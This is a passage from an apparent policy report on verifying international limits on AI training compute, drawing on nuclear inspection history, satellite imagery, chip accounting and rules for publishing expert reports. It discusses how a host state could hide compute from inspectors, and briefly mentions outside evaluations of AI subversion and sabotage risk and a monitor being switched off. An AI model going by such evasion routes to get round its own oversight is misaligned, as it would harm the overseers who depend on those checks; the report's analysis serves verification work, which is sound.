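Whether the gap matters depends on what the host promised. The gap is far too small for a complete run above 10²⁶ operations, although it could contain the last part of one. But the MIRI draft agreement would forbid runs above 10²⁴ operations, and the gap could contain about six runs just over that limit.

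There might also be no gap. If the host used only 32 per cent of the chips' speed, the chips performed almost exactly 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and none are missing. If it used 50 per cent, they performed 3.9 × 10²⁵, and the gap more than doubles. The percentage is therefore the most important number in the account, and one of the hardest to establish. Baker and colleagues report that it can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work and the equipment.

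A cautious mission would assume that the host uses its chips efficiently, since a low estimate would let a cheat hide some of its computing. Training runs commonly reach about 50 per cent of the chips' theoretical peak. Some honest hosts are less efficient than the mission assumes, and this will leave them with operations they cannot explain. They could use electricity records to show that the chips were idle, or let the mission's engineers help them run the cluster better.

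Electricity records can make a fully declared training run look as if a hidden one ran beside it. Developers often recalculate intermediate results during training to save memory, so the chips do more work than the formula 6 × *N* × *D* predicts. The mission has to agree with the host how much recalculation to allow for.

A dishonest host would exaggerate its declared work. It could list one workload twice, or include code for calculations it never ran. The experts have to catch this by checking a random sample of the records. To fill a gap of a fifth, the host would have to falsify about a fifth of the account, which would be hard to hide from such a check.

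### How many records to check

Let *f* be the share of records that contain a violation, *d* the chance that the mission recognises a violation when it checks one, and *n* the number of records it checks. The chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ

Each check succeeds with probability *fd*, because the mission has to pick a bad record and recognise it. The probability that all *n* checks fail is therefore (1 − *fd*)ⁿ. This formula assumes that there are far more records than the mission samples and that the checks are independent.

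If 1 per cent of records contain violations and the mission checks 300, it has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, provided that it recognises every violation it sees. If it recognises only half of them, the chance falls to 78 per cent, and it would need to check about 600 records to get back to 95. For the host that falsified a fifth of its records, 30 checks would give a 96 per cent chance even if the mission recognised only half of the falsified records it checked.

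The number of checks needed does not depend on the total number of records, so this method suits large data centres. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would detect misreporting in 0.1 per cent of records with 96 per cent confidence. But they assume that the mission would recognise every false record it checked. If it recognised only half of them, its chance of detecting the misreporting would be about 80 per cent.

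If the host has found a forgery that always passes the re-run, *d* is zero and a larger sample does not help. The mission can guard against this by using different kinds of tests and having its own specialists try to cheat them. Records should also represent similar amounts of computing. Otherwise the host could put its forbidden run into one enormous record among thousands of tiny ones.

Even an uncertain chance of detection will deter some hosts from cheating. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, borrows a rule from cryptography: cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. With a 78 per cent chance of detection, that loss would have to be about 1.3 times the gain. A government that believes secret AI work would decide a war might still cheat.

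### False alarms

An honest host can also fail a check. If each check wrongly reports a violation 1 per cent of the time, 300 checks will produce three false alarms on average, and the probability of at least one is 95 per cent. Perfect checks would have the same probability of exposing a host that had falsified 1 per cent of its records, so a single alarm would give the mission almost no evidence that the host had cheated.

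The mission could repeat every failed check and count only records that fail twice. If the errors are random, the chance of accusing an honest host falls from 95 per cent to about 3 per cent. But the rule also makes real violations harder to detect. A mission that recognises half the violations each time, independently, will recognise only a quarter of them twice. Its chance of catching the host that falsified 1 per cent of its records falls from 78 to 53 per cent, and it would have to check about 1,200 records to raise that chance to 95 per cent. The mission might do better to treat one failure as a reason to ask for more evidence, and two as grounds for a serious inquiry.

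False alarms become a bigger problem as the number of chips grows. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, which is impressive for one chip, but at the same rate 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for groups of them, since a large training run uses many chips at once.

Repeating a measurement does not remove a systematic error. The US government once claimed that the Soviet Union had broken a treaty limit of 150 kilotons on underground tests. It had estimated the size of the explosions from seismic waves, which lose less strength beneath the Kazakh test site than beneath Nevada. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore looked larger than an equal one in Nevada. The Americans had not corrected enough for this difference, so each new estimate contained the same error. Cochran, who was campaigning for a test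 ban, said in 1987 that better analysis had removed the evidence of a violation.

The stations in Kazakhstan could help to correct the estimates. They recorded explosions in Nevada whose size the US government knew, so scientists could work out how much the seismic waves weakened on the way. An AI mission should similarly run known workloads on the host's chips and on its own before it starts verification, so that it does not mistake a difference between the machines for a lie.

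Some unexplained failures will remain, and a host may blame a real violation on a faulty chip. The system overview recommends that both sides agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive inquiries, ending with a decision on whether the failure was an error or malicious. It gives no details and asks readers to suggest some.

### What a mission could use now

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers most of the mechanisms it reviews to be years from use, but emphasises that access can often substitute for technology. Inspectors allowed into a data centre can start counting chips immediately, while chips that report their own location need better protection against tampering.

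| Step | Possible now, if the host gives access | Still needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Declare | Lists of chips and workloads, with hashed files | Formats that rivals accept |
| Count and seal | Inspectors, cameras and seals | Seals that a state's engineers cannot defeat |
| Record | Electricity meters | Network taps and sensors that both sides have examined and tested at full scale |
| Sample | Random choice of hashes | A reliable way to match hashes to complete workloads |
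| Re-run | Small experiments | Trusted clusters and proven defences against forged workloads |
| Compare | Exact matching of files | Tolerances that suit different chips and kinds of training |

Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* is more optimistic than Scher and Thiergart. It finds that, even on pessimistic assumptions, states could probably verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years with a serious effort.

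Engineers have begun to test parts of the process together. Amodo, the engineering firm that hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot with network taps and re-running on a rack of H200 chips. It reports that another company, Lucid Computing, has connected instruments to racks of H100 servers, and that a government-funded team is trying to defeat the instruments. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which should make its results more informative than a developer's demonstration. Both projects use racks, which are far smaller than a data centre with 10,000 chips.

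Chips could in principle do much of this work themselves. Many already have security features that can sign a record of what the chip ran, which would give the fullest view of a workload. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a determined state. They cite a report by Intel that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions in 2024. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate taps and sensors avoid that expense, and engineers can design them for security alone.

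### Six layers and three approaches

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. The mission has to confirm that the declared work is what the host says it is, that this work obeys the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that no large group of chips is missing from the declaration. A host that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks, so even re-running the declared work very well is of little use if nobody has counted the chips. Finding undeclared clusters requires separate methods.

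RAND's paper then proposes six layers of verification, each meant to cover all four tasks:

1. Security features inside the chips.
2. Network taps.
3. Sensors for current, power and similar measurements, combined with re-running.
4. Programmes for whistleblowers.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. The intelligence services of other states.

With several layers of verification, one may catch a violation that another misses. If two layers each have a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation and fail independently, together they have a 75 per cent chance. In practice, they may fail together. For example, taps and current sensors would both miss a run on 5,000 chips in a building that the inspectors did not know about.

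Shih and colleagues, a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, published their own framework in November 2026 with only three categories. Judging by the category names, oversight-based verification would rely on people and institutions, much like RAND's interviews and whistleblower programmes. Proof-based verification would use evidence that others can check by calculation, such as hashes and re-runs, and infrastructure-based verification would depend on chips, taps and sensors. These categories match RAND's layers only roughly, because RAND puts re-running and sensors in the same layer. National intelligence has no obvious place in the three categories.

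The frameworks also differ in how they combine methods. RAND proposes layers that can each detect cheating without the others, which suits governments that expect some of the technology to fail. Shih and colleagues call their three approaches complementary, so each may need the others. They also discuss how the two countries could develop the tools together. Joint development could matter as much as the choice of tools, since China is unlikely to accept readings from a sealed device designed in the United States.

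Until the instruments are ready, a mission would depend heavily on people. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need little new technology, and a large AI project employs hundreds of people who might notice a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host should regularly send many employees to an office that the mission controls, so that a visit does not identify anyone as an informer. This would make confidential interviews easier to hold in a secretive state, but it would not help if a violation involved only ten people, all of them loyal.

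### Why compute is easier to verify than safety

A mission can put an upper limit on the compute a programme has used, even without knowing the exact total, because a limited number of chips did the work. Safety is harder to verify because it depends on what the model might do in the future, for any user and with any tools. Suppose a mission puts 300 randomly chosen questions to a model and gets no dangerous answers. By the sampling formula, it can be 95 per cent confident that the model answers fewer than about 1 per cent of such questions dangerously. If users ask 100 million similar questions a day, that still allows nearly a million dangerous answers a day. A terrorist would also try many versions of the same request until one worked, and the mission can learn little from a random sample about how soon he would succeed.

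The mission can verify some narrower claims. Scher and Thiergart name three requirements for checking a test result: the mission has to test the right model, both sides' secrets have to stay safe, and the test has to measure what it is supposed to. Hashes can help confirm that the mission has the right model by showing that the tested weights match those in use, and a trusted cluster can help protect both sides' secrets. Ensuring that the test measures the right thing depends on the science of evaluation, which is still at an early stage.

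A mission could therefore report that the model now in use scored below 10 per cent on a particular test of help with biological weapons. It could not determine by inspecting the data centre whether 10 per cent is low enough, or whether the test resembles what a real attacker would do. Governments that want a verifiable promise may prefer a compute limit for this reason, but compute is only an approximate measure of danger. A developer that found a more efficient training method could stay within the limit and still produce a more dangerous model.

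## Detecting sites and work the host has not declared

A mission can rely on a host's declaration only if it knows that the declaration is both correct and complete. Inspectors can test correctness by checking each entry, but they can't use the list to locate sites missing from it.

If the host promises to keep to a stricter limit on computation, the experts have to search much more thoroughly, because a smaller site could exceed it. At the chip speed used in the earlier examples, 5,000 undeclared chips would need about 19 months to perform 10²⁶ operations, but less than six days to reach 10²⁴, the ceiling in the MIRI draft.

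Governments have most experience of such searches in the nuclear field. Four cases differ widely in what the visitors could demand.

| Case | Rights | Main evidence | Finding | What later emerged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona, Israel, 1961–69 | Visits on the host's terms | Guided tours, some records | No sign of weapons work | A hidden plant for separating plutonium |
| Iraq before 1991 | Routine inspection of declared material | Counts of reactor fuel | All declared fuel present | A large secret enrichment programme |
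| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Any site, record or person | Documents, import records, defectors | Secret programmes in the 1990s, no nuclear revival by 2003 | Both findings were right |
| South Africa, 1991–93 | Treaty inspection and an open invitation | Plant records, uranium accounts, later interviews | No gap found in 1992, a dismantled bomb programme confirmed in 1993 | Nothing that contradicts the 1993 finding |

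### Guided visits to Dimona

A reactor creates plutonium inside its uranium fuel, but a chemical plant must separate the plutonium before it can be used in a bomb. In December 1960 an American intelligence committee reported that Israel's project at Dimona, in the Negev desert, included such a plant. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, call it the only known US intelligence report to mention the plant unequivocally. Later reports treated the question as unsettled until the late 1960s. According to Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb*, the committee did not explain how it reached its conclusion, which may have made the report easier to disregard.

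American scientists visited Israel's Dimona reactor in 1961 and 1962, and then once a year from 1964 to 1969. President Kennedy pressed hard for the regular visits, warning Israel's prime minister in 1963 that American support could be "seriously jeopardized" without reliable information about the reactor (National Security Archive, 2019). Yet an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission had already conceded that visitors without the site's internal records could not account for its nuclear material, so the visits would give no assurance that Israel was not using the material for military purposes. Another official had the "disquieting thought" that Israel might build a weapon somewhere else.

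Before the January 1965 visit to Israel's Dimona reactor, the State Department asked for at least two days on site, the operating records, independent measurements and the right to check the location of any plutonium. Prime Minister Levi Eshkol refused. The Americans had to come as "invited guests", and Washington did not object (Cohen and Burr, 2021, *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses*).

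Three experts spent ten hours at Dimona. According to their draft report, attached to Read's State Department memorandum *Dimona Inspection and Need to Implement Initiative to Prevent Nuclear Proliferation* (1965), they cut short technical discussions to get through the minimum programme. They compared uranium records with a partial count. When they asked about uranium bought abroad, their hosts ruled the question outside the scope of the visit. The experts still believed they had seen enough to judge the site, and reported no near-term possibility of a weapons programme there.

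The Americans had assumed that Israel had no separation plant and would need about two years to build one. Without one, Dimona looked like the civilian research centre that Israel described. The State Department was warier than the team, and Read told the White House that Israel might have concealed a decision to build weapons, pointing out that it had already hidden the reactor for about two years. But the department also used the findings of this weak inspection as a reason to let Israel postpone the next visit.

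In April 1966 the Atomic Energy Commission (1966) reported a "bare possibility" that the Dimona reactor had produced about 3 kilograms of plutonium since the previous visit, but thought the reactor was more likely being used for research. The last inspection team, in July 1969, inferred that its own government would not support a real inspection, according to the National Security Archive's *Americans Visit Dimona*. By 1975 US intelligence was convinced that Israel had the bomb, though Israel has never officially confirmed it.

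In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave a British newspaper photographs and a description of the separation plant, which had gone undetected during eight earlier visits. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison.

### Iraq before and after the Gulf War

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which gave the IAEA treaty rights that the Americans lacked at Dimona. IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad about twice a year, counted the declared reactor fuel and found none missing. But they had routine access only to agreed points in declared facilities. Several thousand people were working on a nuclear weapons programme elsewhere at Tuwaitha and at sites Iraq had not declared. The IAEA could have requested a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it had never used that power to search for hidden work and had little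 intelligence about where to look.

After the 1991 war the inspectors could go anywhere, and they had better leads. In June a team acting on intelligence caught up with a convoy of lorries carrying uranium enrichment equipment. Iraqi guards fired into the air, but the inspectors photographed the convoy. In September another team found papers on bomb design in a Baghdad office building. When the team refused to hand the papers back, Iraqi forces held the inspectors in the car park for four days.

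Iraq's biological weapons were harder to find, because a small plant can make them. UNSCOM, the UN commission that relied on borrowed experts, found the best evidence in foreign suppliers' records. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. This was far more than its hospitals needed, and Iraq could not convincingly account for roughly 17 tonnes of it. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents.

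The next month Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Fearing what he would reveal, Iraq handed over more than half a million pages of documents and admitted that it had filled weapons with the agents. Kamel also told UN interviewers that Iraq had since destroyed its banned weapons. He was largely right, but Iraq had destroyed many of them in secret in 1991 and kept poor records, so it could not prove they were gone.

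UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away. By the following March, UNMOVIC had inspected 411 sites, 88 of them for the first time. The IAEA told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that it had found no plausible sign of a revived nuclear programme. It had also established that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. UNMOVIC had found no banned chemical or biological programme, but it would not rule one out while Iraq could not account for its old stocks of anthrax and nerve agent. Its chairman, Hans Blix, said the remaining work would take months.

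The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. Their own search team, the Iraq Survey Group, later found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The IAEA's finding had been right but had not prevented the war. The agency could be firmer than UNMOVIC partly because uranium enrichment needs conspicuous plants and equipment, while hidden anthrax is much harder to rule out.

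### Rebuilding the history of South Africa's programme

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and the IAEA's members asked the agency to verify that South Africa's declaration was complete. The government had already decided to dismantle its nuclear weapons and did not mention them. A year later, the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported "no evidence" that the list of sites or the inventory of material was incomplete.

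The inspectors had chosen which plants to audit. Many operating records went back to the mid-1970s, although the safeguards agreement required operators to keep them for only five years. From these the team calculated a balance for uranium-235, the form of uranium that a bomb needs:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in product + uranium-235 in waste + losses

The two sides did not match at either enrichment plant. The managers had measured the enriched uranium carefully but had no formal system for checking measurements of the leftover depleted uranium, which they considered almost worthless. The difference could therefore have come from poor measurement or from hidden material. Poor measurement was the more likely explanation, because records of electricity use, equipment availability and output at the older plant were consistent with each other and with the declared production.

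The team also asked to see Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari Desert, because of information it had received. It saw a corrugated metal building with a large concrete ramp, took samples and found no evidence of nuclear testing. South Africa had indeed not exploded a bomb there, but it had completed two deep shafts at the range in 1976 and 1977 for nuclear tests.

On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and given them up. It had built six and had material for a seventh. Inspectors could now visit the workshops and vaults and interview the people who had run the programme. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the inspectors matched the identification numbers of surviving components to log books and traced the highly enriched uranium from the weapons back to the civilian authority.

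They also examined thousands more plant records, including those from periods when the older enrichment plant had been idle, and technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to its process. This evidence reduced the gap in the uranium balance to within normal uncertainty. The team then estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made and found the amount consistent with the declaration. This was stronger evidence that the declaration was complete than visits alone, because any undeclared stock from that plant would have had to be small.

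Some of the history could not be recovered, because the government had destroyed most of the classified documents by the day before de Klerk's speech and no records existed of the natural and depleted uranium supplied to the weapons programme. Even with South Africa's co-operation, the work was slow. The IAEA first included the country among those with no indication of undeclared nuclear activities in its statement for 2010, 19 years after the safeguards agreement, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

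The later work supported the 1992 finding on highly enriched uranium, but in 1992 the inspectors had not reported what South Africa had made with it. Similarly, an AI mission might account for every operation a cluster had performed and still not know that the host had trained a forbidden model there for the army.

### What made the difference

The right to choose a site was of limited use without good information. The IAEA picked Vastrap itself and didn't report the shafts, whereas the inspectors who chased the lorries in Iraq knew what they were looking for, with help from foreign intelligence. By 2003, however, inspectors were following intelligence leads to places with no banned weapons. Analysts have also dismissed good intelligence, setting aside a correct report from the 1960s. A mission needs outside leads and the freedom to report that a lead was wrong.

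Inspectors used documents and material accounts to test what people told them. The growth medium showed that Iraq's account was false before inspectors had the production records, and South Africa's old electricity records supported its account. The visitors to Dimona had a few records, only hours to compare them, and no right to take their own measurements.

The usefulness of interviews depended on how freely people could speak. Dimona's director was presenting the official story. South African engineers could talk openly once their president had disclosed the programme. In Iraq in early 2003, many scientists would not meet inspectors without a witness or a tape recorder. In all three countries, insiders supplied much of the decisive information, either by defecting or because their government opened its files. An AI mission should expect to need insiders too, however good its instruments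 are.

### Satellite images of Ajman and Memphis

Large data centres are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests how much outsiders can learn from ordinary daylight images, using one site under construction and one in operation.

The first is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the company Khazna announced a data centre of 20 halls with 5 megawatts each. In October 2024 Khazna said work had begun, and a free satellite image from the day before the announcement showed disturbed ground and the outline of the site. On 21 April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete. But an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and what looked like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures". Its first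 opening date, in the third quarter of 2025, was also unrealistic, and by April it expected to finish the initial phase in December 2026.

The second site is Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, where the AI company xAI had about 200,000 chips. The Federation of American Scientists identified three electrical substations. One looked about the same size as another that the local utility had said was 150 megawatts, so its capacity was probably similar. The utility's later statements broadly confirmed this.

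Aerial photographs from a flight arranged by local campaigners also exposed a possible breach of the rules at xAI's Memphis site. The company had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but by April 2025 there were 35 on the site. The federation argues that a satellite could also have shown the turbines. It counted 12 in a satellite image from October, within the 15 that xAI was by then allowed.

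In both places, the analysts knew where to look. The federation considers daylight imagery "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch", because a data hall can resemble a warehouse and a small one may occupy part of an existing building. Cloud can hide a site, and recent high-resolution images cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each. Images taken during construction may show how many rows of servers the builders planned, but the finished roof hides the chips.

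The Memphis site has 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. At that rate, a cluster of 30,000 such chips, enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in 96 days, would need 45 megawatts. The federation's study concentrates on data centres of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, so a cluster that could break the example limit might be too small for its method to detect.

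A host can also hide extra capacity at a known site. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates a data centre's power from its visible cooling equipment. Its estimates for the Colossus data centre ran from about 200 to 500 megawatts. The difference would power another 200,000 chips, so this method could not have ruled out a large undeclared cluster inside the declared buildings.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared imaging particularly promising for finding undeclared sites, because chips give off heat that is difficult to mask. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can distinguish heat sources 3.5 metres across. But factories also give off heat, so an analyst would still need other evidence that a warm building contained AI chips.

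### Electricity, chip sales and people

Electricity records can reveal a data centre that looks like a warehouse from above. National totals are far too coarse, because a 45-megawatt cluster running all year would account for only about 0.004 per cent of the roughly 10 trillion kilowatt-hours China uses annually. A mission would need figures for individual substations or large customers, which a host can treat as secret. Even with those figures, it would miss a site with its own generators unless it checked fuel deliveries.

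Chip sales are the closest equivalent in AI to Iraq's purchases of growth medium. The manufacturer knows how many chips it shipped and to whom, so a mission can add up the deliveries and subtract the chips it has seen. Wasil and colleagues suggest combining customs data with reports from banks about unusual purchases. They cite an American programme, Blue Lantern, in which officials check the buyers of defence equipment before and after shipment. Such records do not depend entirely on the host unless it makes its own chips, in which case the mission would also have to inspect the chip factories.

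Small errors in a chip count matter. If a country has four million advanced chips and the mission's count is off by 1 per cent, it could miss 40,000, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about 72 days. Owners also scrap, resell and lose chips, so even an honest host's records will have gaps. The case of South Africa's depleted uranium suggests that a mission should ask owners to keep good records even of chips they regard as worthless.

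Staff movements provide weaker clues. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that his American colleagues had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly suspected a secret programme. In 1963 a US diplomat in Tel Aviv proposed keeping "a fairly careful watch" on a dozen or so top Israeli scientists to detect a rush for the bomb. If twenty well-known AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing today, they might have joined a state project, or a company might have hired them and forbidden them to publish. Such clues can justify a question to the host, but hardly an accusation. An international mission that followed scientists around would soon lose the host's consent.

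Whistleblowers can say what a building is for. The formula for sampling records also gives the chance that someone who knows about a violation will report it. If each of 500 people has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is 92 per cent. With ten people, it is 5 per cent. In practice the chances are not independent, because one harsh punishment can silence everybody.

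Rewards might encourage people to report undeclared sites and work. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues mention three people who shared $83 million after the bank Merrill Lynch paid $415 million for misusing customers' money. But American law protected these whistleblowers. Someone who reports a state's secret programme, as Vanunu did, may need a way out of the country and a promise of asylum, and their family may need the same.

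Informants can also lie. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence about mobile germ-weapon laboratories, and the United States used his story to argue for invading Iraq in 2003. Inspectors visited a site he had described in February of that year and found nothing to support his account. He later admitted that he had made it up. A mission should treat a whistleblower's report as a reason to inspect, and should have the right to do so quickly.

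### Work that leaves weak traces

All these methods work best against large, fixed installations. Baker and colleagues limit their study of verification to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Smaller work would escape most of these methods.

Small experiments are one example of work that could go undetected. A hundred chips could perform 10²² operations, the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval, in about three days. They would draw about 150 kilowatts, which a university building might use anyway. A team could therefore discover a much more efficient training method without a satellite or a customs officer detecting the work.

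Stolen weights leave even less evidence, because a thief who copies a finished model avoids the training run. The two-terabyte model in the earlier example would fit in the memory of 32 H100 chips, which need about as much electricity as forty American homes. Those chips could not serve millions of users, but they could run the model on a few tasks. Protecting the weights is therefore more useful than searching for copies.

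A host could also spread a large training run over many sites. If it divided 30,000 chips among 60 buildings, each building would need only 0.75 megawatts. The sites would have to exchange a lot of data over slower connections than those inside one data centre, so training would be less efficient. More people would also know about the run. But the mission would be looking for 60 unremarkable buildings, so the chip accounts and whistleblowers would be more useful than pictures.

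A mission should state the smallest hidden cluster that its methods would probably have found. "We found no undeclared site" is of little use to other governments if they can't tell whether the search would have detected a cluster of 500 chips or only one of 50,000.

### Challenge inspections and automatic triggers

Once a particular building is under suspicion, somebody has to go inside to check it. In a challenge inspection, one party to an agreement demands an inspection of a suspected site on another party's territory. The demand is in effect a public accusation. The accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused government can claim that they have cleared it. These risks, along with reluctance to accuse a country with a powerful patron, help explain why the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge procedure has never been used.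 States can also raise a suspicion privately, which carries less risk.

North Korea refused a similar demand in 1993. IAEA measurements the year before did not match its account of how much plutonium it had made, and American satellite images pointed to two places where it might be hiding nuclear waste. The agency demanded a special inspection in February, and in March North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors never got in, but the refusal strengthened the suspicion that North Korea was hiding something.

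Such demands need not be so rare. In Stockholm in 1986, 35 European and North American states each agreed to accept up to three inspections of their military activities a year, with no right of refusal. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987, and such visits soon became ordinary. An army exercise is less sensitive than a secret weapons plant, but an annual allowance still makes a request look less like an accusation. An AI agreement could give each party a few inspections to use without stating a reason.

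The automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would remove the need for an accuser, but they could produce many false alarms. A system that monitored 1,000 large industrial sites and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them each month would send inspectors on 120 needless visits a year. If one site did hide a forbidden cluster, and the system was certain to flag it, about one visit in 121 would find it.

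Requiring two independent warnings, such as unexplained electricity use and missing chips, would reduce the false alarms to about one a year. Like the rule that a record must fail twice, it would also miss more real violations. The warnings may not be independent, because a new server factory would use more electricity and receive a lot of chips. A host that knew the thresholds could try to stay just below them.

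A single warning could instead oblige the host to explain itself within a few days, with a visit only if the explanation failed. Many visits could also be short, because an inspector can tell an aluminium smelter from a hall of servers at the door, without reading a document or touching a computer. If there are servers inside, the mission will need the fuller access it has at declared sites. The host may refuse even a look through the door at a military base, so the agreement has to settle beforehand whether such sites are open to challenge.

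## What happens after the experts report

Suppose a mission has finished checking whether the host kept to the compute limit of 10²⁶ operations. Its best estimate is that the host used 1.15 × 10²⁶ operations to train one model, but because of measurement error the true figure could be between 0.95 × 10²⁶ and 1.35 × 10²⁶. The host insists that it stayed within the limit.

The estimate and its range are a technical finding, which the experts should make and no government should be able to change. Whether the finding amounts to a violation is partly a political judgement, because it depends on how much proof the parties require. This estimate would be enough for governments that act on probable violations, but those that want near certainty would ask for more evidence. Governments should make this decision because they have to weigh the danger of a forbidden model against the damage from a false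 accusation, and live with the consequences.

### From draft to decision

The Chemical Weapons Convention separates finding facts from judging compliance. After a challenge inspection, the inspectors have 20 days to show the host a draft report. The host can ask the secretariat not to circulate confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons, but the secretariat decides which changes to accept. The final report, due within 30 days of the inspection, contains the facts and describes how well the host cooperated. The Executive Council, made up of member states, then judges whether the host broke the treaty. States have not yet used this procedure in a real dispute.

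A host can also reply in its own document. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) told the agency's board that Iran had set out its objections to the director general's latest report in a separately circulated explanatory note. This arrangement is safer for an AI mission because readers can compare the two texts and the host cannot soften the experts' wording.

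Facts and judgements are not always easy to separate. In December 1998 the two bodies inspecting Iraq reported on its cooperation at the same time. The IAEA said it had received the cooperation it needed. Richard Butler of UNSCOM said Iraq had not cooperated fully, although he also recorded that most visits to monitored sites had gone smoothly. His conclusion depended on how much weight he gave to a smaller number of refusals. Butler was within his task in making this judgement, because the Security Council had asked for it. But American and British aircraft began bombing Iraq while the Council was still discussing his report, and his choice of words became part of the argument over the bombing.

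Governments can also deliberately confuse technical findings with political decisions. Russia, China and Iran objected when the IAEA's board voted in September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, saying this risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Yet the agency's statute gives this decision to the board, whose members are governments. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion piece, points out that the board "shall report" non-compliance under the statute, but put off doing so three times. An AI agreement should set a deadline for reporting non-compliance.

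### What the host may remove

OpenAI's terms for its embedded assessments are a current example of disclosure rules. Apollo Research will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on testing, internal use and the detection of subversion. Under the terms, as quoted by Zvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions and how far readers can still assess them.

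Employees' testimony is harder to publish. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, and Apollo can neither confirm nor refute this from the logs. Apollo would need OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish the claim. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is better than silence, but it lets the organisation under examination decide whether readers see the engineer's account. A mission to a state should be free to share unconfirmed testimony with the other parties in confidence, labelled as unconfirmed and without details that identify the witness.

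Transluce will not be able to tell the public its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. The same rule in a national programme could keep the most important findings from the public, since the state may never release its strongest models.

Even a small cut to an expert report can matter. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method for assessing the risks of gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI published. OpenAI's check of the text before publication did not change METR's conclusions, but METR removed one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft while discussing how the company had followed up a recommendation for clearer risk thresholds. OpenAI considers such drafts confidential. The cut removed some of the evidence of how OpenAI had responded to outside advice, and readers know about the cut only because METR disclosed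 it.

Someone other than the host state should be able to read what the host removes from the experts' report. Anthropic let METR see the unredacted version of a report on sabotage risks, and METR commented publicly on whether the proposed redactions were appropriate. The host and the mission could appoint a referee to do the same and settle any dispute within ten days. The referee could allow the host to remove a chip's location or a training method, but never a finding.

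### Who receives the report

| Recipient | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The host alone | Staff speak more freely, and the host can repair faults quickly | The host can bury the finding |
| The other parties | The governments that relied on the promise learn whether the host kept it | A rival can exaggerate the finding or leak secrets |
| An international board | States outside the dispute take part in the judgement | Alliances and long negotiations delay a decision |
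| The public | Nobody can quietly suppress the finding | Publication can reveal secrets and make compromise harder |

An advisory mission can reasonably report to the host alone, as UNIDO's consultants did in India, but a verification mission must also report to the other parties, because they made promises of their own in return. In the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, each party must be able to verify compliance to its own satisfaction, and the United States and China also keep their own verification efforts. This suits rivals that would not accept an outsider's findings, but the two governments might then reach opposite conclusions about the same data centre, and a third country would have to decide which to believe.

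The IAEA sent its June 2026 report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, to its board and the Security Council at the same time. The report is marked "For official use only", but anyone can read it on the website Iran Watch. News agencies also saw the confidential report of 13 November on the day it went to member states. A mission that sends a report to dozens of governments should assume that journalists will get it.

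An AI mission should therefore write two versions of its report from the start. The parties and any board would receive the full report, with the most sensitive evidence available only in a reading room. On the same day, the public would receive a single page stating the claim, the finding, how confident the experts are in it, and any access the host refused.

### When the host ends cooperation

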